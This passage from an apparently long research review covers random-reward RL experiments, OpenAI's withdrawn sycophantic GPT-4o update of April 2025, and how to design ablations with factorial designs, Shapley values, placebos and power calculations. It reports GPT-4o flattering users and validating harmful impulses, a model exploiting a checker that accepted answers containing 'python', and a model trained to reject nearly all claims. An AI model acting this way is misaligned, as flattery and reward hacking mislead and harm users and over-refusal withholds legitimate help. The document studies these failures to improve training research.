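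|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model could hardly do this without having memorised many of them. The newer tests serve as a control, showing that Qwen isn't just good at guessing how maths problems end.

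A model can memorise test questions and still improve for another reason, so Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, explains the earlier results.

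However, the experiment changed more than contamination. Long sums with decimal answers are a different task from competition maths, and old habits such as writing Python may be less useful for them. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward gave no partial credit. A closer comparison would use new competition problems similar to the old ones.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. As Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, it became more certain of the MATH-500 solutions but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became less certain of the solutions and worse at predicting the text. Scaling certain neurons in Qwen's middle layers raised or lowered its score on contaminated tests, which suggests that those neurons help retrieve the answers. But the team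 treated any question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show, because a model might also start getting a question right by reasoning better.

Wu and colleagues' own result on MinervaMath fits the memorisation explanation poorly. MinervaMath was one of the two benchmarks whose scores changed most under wrong rewards, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in their check. The model may have memorised solutions without the exact wording of the questions, or something other than memory may have raised the score.

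Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that clipping is what strengthens the memorised answers.

### Whether a strong model needs a good reward

Chen and colleagues reject both explanations and argue that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. They trained a Llama model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training broke down about 50 steps later. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, although it may have seen the test questions too.

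This is good evidence that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and its teacher. The result for the smaller Qwen model is also uncertain, since Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved that model, though more slowly.

Their theory measures how much of the correct signal a random reward destroys. Suppose 14 of 16 answers are right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct reward gives the right answers a combined advantage of

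$$14 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{14}{16}\right) = 1.75$$

and a random reward destroys 1.75 of this on average. With 8 right answers, the combined advantage is 4 and the average loss is also 4. Stronger models therefore lose less, and the loss varies less from one group to the next, which explains why their training is steadier. But in both cases the random reward destroys the whole signal on average, so this calculation doesn't explain why any model improves.

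### The same noise given to different models

The question was still open in October 2026. Gupta and Joshi list the same three explanations and note that the studies supporting them used different prompts, clipping and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that none of the three explanations fully accounts for. They used checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and newly generated school maths problems, which the model can't have memorised. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. Near the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a later phase with more selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points. They call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic.

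The last stage is less stable than its name suggests. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The problems were new, but the mid-training data may well have included problems of the same type.

Mao and colleagues then varied the model that writes the answers independently of the model that trains on them. Two checkpoints each wrote a set of answers, and each checkpoint trained on both sets with identical random rewards. The table shows average gains over 16 runs.

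| | Answers from the earlier checkpoint | Answers from the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint learns | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Later checkpoint learns | 4.5 points | 13.7 points |

This is a factorial design with an estimated interaction of 6.9 points. The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' theory can't explain that, because both checkpoints received the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards. But the runs varied widely. One of the runs in the 4.5-point average went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy.

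In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Random tokens can't teach a model maths, so the training must have made it better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be shallow, such as a more reliable way of generating answers.

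### Running the placebo

These results make a random reward a sensible control whenever researchers credit a method's gains to its reward, including rewards for honesty or harmlessness. The length-only reward in the experiments on human feedback was a similar control, but a random reward is more neutral because it favours no kind of answer. By contrast, Shao and colleagues' format reward trains a model to box its answers, and their wrong-answer reward may favour reasoning that is nearly right.

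A reward that favours a particular feature can also greatly reduce accuracy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

Subtracting the placebo's gain from the full gain gives a rough estimate of what the model learned from the correct reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference is 7.7 points. But with correct rewards, the model first wrote more Python and later less, as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. It may have replaced its old habit of writing Python with this new skill, in which case 7.7 points understates what it learned.

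The control also has to cover more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others. A researcher who had used only Qwen would have credited the new reward signal, even though much of the result depended on the model.

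Finally, the test questions should be newer than the model. On MATH-500, random rewards looked almost as good as correct ones, but on the 2025 AIME they did not. Random rewards can produce very different results from one run to the next, so the placebo needs several seeds as well.

### Verdicts

- Information about which answers are right produced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500: **reassigned**, to what the model had already learned. Random rewards produced 74% of the gain.
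- Correct rewards improve performance on new problems more than random ones do: **confirmed**, by separate teams using Qwen and OLMo models, although random rewards also worked well in some OLMo runs.
- Clipping turns random rewards into better scores: **contested**. Turning it off removed the average gain in one study and often helped in another.
- Memorised test questions explain the gains from random rewards: **narrowed**, to tests older than the model. Even there, nobody has separated memory from habits such as writing code.
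- Random rewards help models that are already strong: **contested**. Studies disagree about the smaller Qwen model, and two OLMo checkpoints gained different amounts from identical answers and rewards.

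## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the cost of releasing changes together

A reward built from users' reactions favours whatever users like, and many people like flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a reward to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in an update that included several other changes. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It told people what they wanted to hear, even when that was wrong or bad for them.

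### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* for April 25 list better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and a more proactive manner, but don't mention the new reward.

Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI was more worried that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

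By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began moving users back to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from May 2, 2025, lists changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". The feedback change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

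Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account with a single cause. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the parts of the update and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is closer to OpenAI's first explanation than to its second.

### How a new reward can overwhelm an old one

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. It believes the changes in the April 2025 update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI hasn't published the weights or said what the primary signal measures, but an invented example shows how this could happen.

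Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model gives a frank answer or a flattering one with equal probability. The primary reward is 1.0 higher for the frank answer. A new thumbs reward, after weighting, is 0.6 higher for the flattering answer, and another change adds a further 0.6 in favor of flattery. Under the objective used for InstructGPT, with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the flattering answer's total reward minus the frank answer's.

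| Changes made | Flattering answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | under 0.01% |
| Thumbs reward only | −0.4 | 2% |
| Other change only | −0.4 | 2% |
| Both | +0.2 | 88% |

With either change alone, the frank answer still earns more reward, and a tester would see almost no flattery. With both, the flattering answer earns more. Although the rewards are additive, the two changes together affect behaviour more than the sum of their separate effects, because training amplifies whichever answer earns more reward.

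One reason to expect a thumbs reward to favour flattery is that the person who rates a response also wrote the message it answers. John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, suspects that this overlap causes sycophancy (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). Lambert thinks the thumbs reward was probably too easy to over-optimise, since reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is simplest.

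Meta ran a controlled experiment on a similar reward, a prediction of whether a user would react to the answer with a heart emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, so at the highest setting helpfulness's share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%.

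In live tests, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The models' tone became "more positive and bubbly", and over-optimising the reward could produce repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A cheerful tone isn't the same as sycophancy, but the experiment shows that rewarding users' reactions can increase approval and reduce helpfulness without any other change to the model.

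### When the parts look fine

In most of the earlier cases, people credited an ingredient with a gain, and later tests of the separate pieces showed that it had contributed less than they thought. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had already tested the pieces separately, as it routinely does before combining them into one model, and those tests revealed no problem.

The harm may have come from an interaction, appearing only when the changes were combined. The invented example shows how that could happen, but the evidence fits two other explanations equally well.

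One possible explanation is that each change did a little harm and the effects added up. If five changes each raised the rate of flattery by two percentage points, the total increase would be ten points without any interaction between them, and each test might have missed a two-point increase. Another is that a single change did most of the harm and its test didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI admits that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so "beneficial individually" can only mean beneficial on what OpenAI measured.

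A short trial of a new reward could also easily miss a problem that grows with training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one judge's instructions emphasised the value and another's emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed with users inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained to emphasise the opposites. The gap was 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones gave mixed results.

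### What the release checks left out

OpenAI tested the finished combination with automatic evaluations of skills and behaviour, safety tests, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model. The automatic results generally looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on those measures.

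OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI released the model because the users in the A/B test liked it.

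So the update's testing lacked a measure of sycophancy, although such measures existed and Anthropic had built one in 2022. In one common test, the model answers a maths or medical question, the user disputes the answer, and testers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Running such a test on the finished model might well have stopped the release, whether one change or several caused the sycophancy.

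It wouldn't have told OpenAI what to fix. To learn that, the company needed to run the same test on different combinations of the changes. Some combinations don't require training another model, because a tester can simply supply or withhold a user's saved memories. Two trained models, one with the thumbs reward and one without, would therefore be enough to test the reward and the memories separately and together.

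OpenAI has since used a check that takes even less work on a different problem. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company compared the scores given to answers with and without these words on the same task. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI could have run the same check on the thumbs reward before training any model on it, using pairs of frank and flattering answers. That would have shown whether the reward favoured flattery, but not how it would combine with the other changes.

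### What later research adds

OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the causes, so its explanation is still its early assessment from May 2025. Nobody outside the company can run such an experiment, because the data and the intermediate models are private. But later studies of other models are relevant to the individual suspected causes.

OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a fairly broad one. They gave 14 models a message containing a questionable claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before it. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the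 increase wasn't just due to the extra text.

The users were invented, and ChatGPT's memory doesn't necessarily present information this way. The effects also weren't cumulative. When a long conversation with the same user came between the profile and the message, the increase over no personal information was only 3.5 points, perhaps because the profile was then far from the question.

The evidence on human feedback is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, people clearly favoured the more agreeable answer, even when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In another dataset, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The effect of feedback evidently depends on who gives it and what they are asked, and thumbs-up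 and thumbs-down clicks look more like the Arena votes.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether feedback is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on the released checkpoints of three open models, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after SFT came in OLMo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

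None of those models were trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's new reward as a cause. The study is also about where sycophancy comes from in general, whereas GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic from one update to the next. But each GPT-4o update repeats the later training stages, including SFT, so the "fresher data" that OpenAI mentions only in passing could have mattered more than its explanation suggests, depending on what the data was.

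### What it cost not to know

OpenAI reversed the update quickly because going back to an old version doesn't require knowing what went wrong with the new one. Finding the cause takes longer. The goblin habit had a single source, but OpenAI still needed about four months after first noticing it in November 2025 to trace it to the reward responsible. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it.

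A rollback also removes everything in the update, so users lost whatever the April version had gained in science and maths, which nobody had complained about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that replaced it was sycophantic too, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant giving up improvements in maths, science and coding. If OpenAI had known which part of the March update made the model flatter users, it might have been able to train a version without that behaviour. Instead, the March version remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included it among the models he called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

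The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody knows how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented, but when a developer keeps a bad change to save the good ones released with it, users bear some of the harm.

The lessons for the next release are also uncertain. In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. If the thumbs reward was to blame, changing the feedback makes sense. If personal information was part of the cause, some kinds of personalisation could make the problem worse. Training for the choice of personalities also had a side effect, because it included the reward that led to the goblins.

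Most of OpenAI's other announced reforms concern detection. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, agreed to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, and promised to take its expert testers more seriously. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further check, in which a finished candidate model responds to real past conversations and software looks for unwanted behaviour. For 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of those seen after release. This check tests the whole combination under realistic conditions, so it could catch a harm that no test of the parts would reveal. However, it simulates only one reply at a time and doesn't identify which change is responsible.

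PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's own figures that sycophantic answers on targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with the next model, GPT-5. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in a great many ways, so the improvement doesn't show what had gone wrong in April 2025.

### Verdicts

- The combination, and not any single change, made GPT-4o sycophantic: **contested**. OpenAI's second explanation points to the combination and the Times's reporting to the feedback reward, and no published experiment decides between them.
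- Each change was beneficial on its own: **narrowed**, to the qualities OpenAI measured, which didn't include sycophancy.
- Personal information about the user makes models more sycophantic: **narrowed**, to profiles that match the user, with the largest effect when they come just before the question. No published test covers ChatGPT's own memory feature.

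## How to design an experiment that separates the ingredients

OpenAI tested the parts of its GPT-4o update and then the whole update, but it has published no results for the combinations in between. An experiment that separates the ingredients tests those combinations. It also has to guard against unequal tuning, badly chosen measures and chance, because any of these can lead researchers to credit the wrong ingredient.

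Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of dangerous requests, and its developer makes two changes. Change A fine-tunes the chatbot on refusals that a larger model wrote. Change B adds preference training, in which a language model picks the safer of two answers. With both changes, the chatbot gives harmful answers to 7% of the requests, and the developer wants to know which change caused the drop.

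### List every difference

A also adds the larger model's writing style and extra training steps, while B adds a labeller, new prompts and still more training. If the developer removes A by skipping that stage, the comparison model misses training steps as well as the refusals. The developer could replace the stage with the same number of ordinary chats. But Fraser and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so this filler might itself weaken them and make A look better than it is. Training one version with the stage skipped and another with filler would show whether this matters.

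Published methods often change several things at once. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) modifies Safe RLHF, an existing method that trains a chatbot with a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. It replaces the cost model, the kind of labels that model learns from, and the formula that enforces the safety limit during training. Human raters compared the finished chatbots and gave the new one a 59% win rate on harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win.

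They also tested the cost models as classifiers. Out of 1,000 answers from the older chatbot, the old cost model marked 94 as safe. The new one marked 786, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The cost model is therefore a likely source of the gain, but a better classifier doesn't necessarily produce a better chatbot. Two more chatbots would help to settle this, one with the new cost model and the old formula, and one with the old cost model and the new formula. They still wouldn't separate the effect of the new cost model from the effect of its new labels.

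### Choose the comparison

Suppose the developer trains all four versions of the chatbot and gets these shares of harmful answers.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 9% |
| With A | 8% | 7% |

Removing A from the finished chatbot raises harm from 7% to 9%, or 2 points, and removing B raises it by 1 point. Adding A alone to the original chatbot lowers harm from 20% to 8%, or 12 points, and adding B alone lowers it by 11. The full improvement is 13 points, but the effects of removal add up to only 3 points and the effects of addition add up to 23.

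The gap comes from the interaction, which is the effect of both changes together minus their separate effects. With the reduction in harm as the score $y$, the interaction is $13 - 12 - 11 = -10$ points. Either change alone delivers most of the improvement, so adding the other helps little.

Some overlap was inevitable, because subtracting 23 points from 20% would leave a harmful share below zero. Comparing proportions may be fairer. A alone leaves 40% of the original harm and B alone leaves 45%. If each had the same proportional effect when the other was present, the pair would leave a harmful share of $20\% \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 3.6\%$. The actual figure is 7%, so the changes overlap on this scale too. In other cases an interaction can disappear when the scale changes, so a report of an interaction should state the scale.

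The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, splits the total by averaging over the orders in which the developer could have made the changes:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[y(A) - y(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[y(A,B) - y(B)\big] = \tfrac12(12 + 2) = 7$$

B gets $\tfrac12(11 + 1) = 6$, and the two shares add up to 13.

| Method | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 | 1 | What would the finished chatbot lose without this change? |
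| Adding alone | 12 | 11 | What would this change do for the original chatbot? |
| Shapley average | 7 | 6 | What share of the 13 points goes to each change, averaged over both orders? |

The removal figures apply only to dropping one change. Dropping both lowers the score by 13 points, not 3. The Shapley average is useful for summarizing each ingredient in a single number, but it doesn't predict the result of any actual decision. A's average is 7 points, but neither adding A nor removing it changes the score by 7.

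Similar problems come up in other fields. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) divides an investment portfolio's return among the decisions behind it, and gives an example in which removal credits every part with zero. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the Shapley value to training settings such as the learning rate. Earlier ablation methods switched settings one at a time from default to tuned values, so they followed a single order. *HyperSHAP* considers every subset of settings, so it can capture interactions.

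Testing every subset of ingredients quickly becomes difficult, because each extra ingredient doubles the number of models to train. With two ingredients, the Shapley value equals the average effect from a factorial design. With three or more, the two start to differ because the factorial average weights every combination equally, while the Shapley value gives extra weight to the smallest and largest combinations. Only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the total effect of the combined method.

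### Match the tuning

Suppose the developer tries nine learning rates for the full bundle and keeps the best, but trains the other three versions once each on default settings. Suppose all nine rates are equally good, and safety scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the nine will then look about 3 points safer than it is, by luck. That is more than the 2 points of safety lost when A is removed.

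Each version should get the same number of tuning trials. The developer should then retrain each version with its best settings and new seeds, and exclude the original winning run from the result because its score may have been partly luck.

Methods tuned with equal effort can end up with different settings. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, compared two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Separate searches led to a peak learning rate of 0.002 for AdamW and 0.016 for Muon, so running both at the same rate would have handicapped at least one of them. However, separate tuning means the experiment compares two whole recipes, each an optimiser with its own settings. Using default settings for every method takes less work, but it can make a good method look bad, as may have happened to SimPO in Li's experiments.

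### Fix the measures before training

A developer who compares four chatbots on a dozen tests will probably find some test that favors whichever change they hope to credit. Writing down the main measure, the seeds and the analysis before training keeps them from choosing these to fit the results. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, used a plan file written before the first run to fix the two network designs, the task, the training budget and the rule for drawing all 30 seeds.

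The test must be hard enough that scores can still rise when an ingredient is added. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse to act on an analysis when the evidence doesn't support its causal claim. The model refused correctly on all 40 test items after supervised fine-tuning, and again after the reinforcement learning that followed. The test therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning added anything, though a harder test might have shown this.

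It also helps to check for the easiest way to cheat. A chatbot that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so the developer in the example should also count refusals of harmless requests. Yin ran an equivalent check and found that the trained model wrongly rejected 1.1% of 281 sound claims, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

The grader also needs checking. For another of Yin's models, an automatic judge marked 56% of the refusals as correct, but in two separate sessions, model-based raters that weren't told which model had written each answer accepted 5%.

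At least one measure should be far from the training data. If A consists of refusals in ordinary chats, the developer could test the chatbot as an agent with tools, where a harmful act looks quite different. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by up to 19 points on school maths but by less than half a point on general reasoning benchmarks.

### Choose the number of runs

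The number of runs depends on how large a difference the developer wants to detect and how much runs vary by chance. For a comparison of two versions, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs of each version, $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha = 1.96$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, $z_\beta = 0.84$. With $\Delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$, this gives $2 \times 2.8^2 = 15.7$, or about 16 runs of each version.

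*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, uses the same formula with a spread $\sigma$ of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma stresses that $\sigma$ has to be the spread between independent runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of a single run, or the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions, gives a meaningless answer.

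A two-by-two design gets more out of each run. With 8 runs in each of the four cells, 16 runs include A and 16 don't, and the same 32 runs divide equally by B. The developer can therefore estimate both average effects for the price of one ordinary comparison. Interactions cost more, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and picks up noise from all four cells. The runs needed per cell are

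$$m_{\text{average}} \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \qquad\qquad m_{\text{interaction}} \approx \frac{4\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For 2 points, this comes to about 8 per cell for an average effect and 32 for an interaction, or 128 runs in total.

The interaction in the example is 10 points, though, so the formula gives fewer than two runs per cell. Three per cell, or twelve in total, would be comfortably enough to show that A and B overlap heavily, but not whether A is worth keeping. With three runs with A and three without, the 95% interval around the 2-point difference would extend about 4.5 points either way, so A might do nothing in the finished chatbot or might prevent 6 points of harm. Reliably detecting A's 2-point effect takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting B's 1-point effect takes 63. Developers most often use an ablation to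 find out whether they can drop an ingredient, and in this example that question takes the most runs to answer.

Real training can be noisier than this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the standard deviation across seeds was about 4.4 points. Detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken 40. Mao and colleagues tested altered training questions with 16 or 32 seeds per condition, 128 runs in all, which is unusually thorough.

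Pairing can lower the bill. If two versions share a seed, and with it the order of the training data, some of the luck is common to both and cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. *Memory or a Clock?* gives the number of pairs as

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,V}{\Delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the paired differences. If scores with the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, $V$ equals $\sigma^2$, and 8 pairs do the work of 16 separate runs of each version. More test questions also reduce $V$, but only the part that comes from measurement. Variation between training runs remains however long the test is. And the developer should check that changing the seed really changes the model, which it didn't in most of Li's early runs.

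Having too few participants has caused problems in psychotherapy research. In a well-known trial, Jacobson and colleagues tested the components of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. One group received the full therapy, another received two of its components, and a third received only behavioural activation, which gets patients doing more rewarding things. Each group had 50 patients and the results didn't differ significantly, so some observers concluded that behavioural activation was enough.

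*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) cites an estimate that such a trial needs 274 patients per group to detect the smallest clinically important difference, 0.24 standard deviations. By the formula above, groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56. Since all three groups received behavioural activation, the trial also couldn't test whether behavioural activation works. Watkins and Newbold's own trial spread 767 adults over 32 combinations of seven components, with every participant contributing to the estimate for every component.

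### Add a placebo

Enough runs can show that B lowers harm, but not that the labels are the reason, because B also adds prompts and training steps. A placebo for B would use the same prompts, answers and number of steps, but the preferred answer in each pair would be chosen at random. If the placebo alone lowered harm from 20% to 17%, the choice of labels would account for 8 of the 11 percentage points by which B lowers harm, and the other 3 would come from something else in the procedure.

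A stricter placebo comes from experiments on learned helplessness in animals. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical models. One model in each pair earned rewards for its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered, so only the link between answers and rewards differed. In every pair, the model that had controlled its rewards later learned a new task faster. Schulz also trained models with no reward signal, and these learned about as fast as the models without control. Without this comparison, the gap might have meant that uncontrollable rewards slow later learning.

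Agents sometimes improve when they also learn to predict what they will see next, supposedly because this teaches them how their world works. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) overturned that explanation with a placebo. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to predict its next observations, then replaced the real observations with shuffled or random text.

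| Extra training (first seed) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Real observations | 68.6% |
| Shuffled or random text, average | 78.8% |
| Same computation, nothing to predict | 48.6% |

The last row was no better than ordinary training, so computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The extra updates seem to help, but not because of the text's content. With a second seed, real observations reached 57.9% and a placebo reached 67.9%. Two seeds are too few to show that the placebo works better than real observations, but anyone who credits the gain to a model of the world needs to provide evidence for that.

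The content still mattered in some settings. In an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs trained at full strength on real observations collapsed, while the third gave the study's best result with real observations. No run trained on meaningless text collapsed.

A placebo can also make a model worse. Yin built one by scrambling which answer went with which claim in the training data, and predicted that it would change the model's score by no more than 10 points. Instead, correct refusals fell from 25% to 5%, and the model learned to reject almost everything, including 91% of sound claims. The trained model's gain was 95 points over this placebo but 75 over the original model. An experiment with a placebo therefore also needs an untreated baseline. The developer in the example should expect the same problem if a placebo for A attaches refusals to the wrong requests.

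*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) has good controls but too little data. It used the same household simulation to test whether scoring each step of a failed attempt helps an agent decide where to go back and try something else. Trying a different action at the step chosen by score worked 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action there. But the agent might have done equally well by going back to a random step, and against that control the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3.

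The study had only 30 failed attempts. If the estimate stayed at 3.3 points, it would take roughly 160 attempts for the interval to exclude zero. A language-model judge's scores agreed slightly with the measured importance of the steps, but the data couldn't show whether they agreed better than a shuffled copy of those scores did.

Zhang also ran a short training experiment with one seed and six updates. Rewards differed within only 7 of the 96 groups of attempts, so the model had little to learn from. The final difference was −1.6 points, with an interval from −10 to 7. Zhang had decided beforehand that a difference under 5 points wouldn't justify a larger experiment, and rightly reports the question as open, since the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

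### When there are too many combinations

Suppose the developer adds a third change, C, which in truth does nothing. Three changes have eight combinations, and the developer can afford four.

| Changes made | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| A only | 8% |
| B only | 9% |
| C only | 20% |
| A, B and C | 7% |

This is a fractional factorial design, a balanced selection from the full set. Versions with A average 7.5% and versions without it average 14.5%, a 7-point reduction. The same calculation gives a 6-point reduction for B. But versions with C average 13.5% and versions without it average 8.5%, so C seems to increase harm by 5 points.

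C does no damage. In these four versions, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, so the calculation for C is identical to the one for the interaction between A and B. Statisticians call this aliasing. It makes the overlap between A and B look like damage from C, and running more seeds would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The usual comparison of a bundle with its baseline is the extreme case, because A is present exactly when B is, so no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

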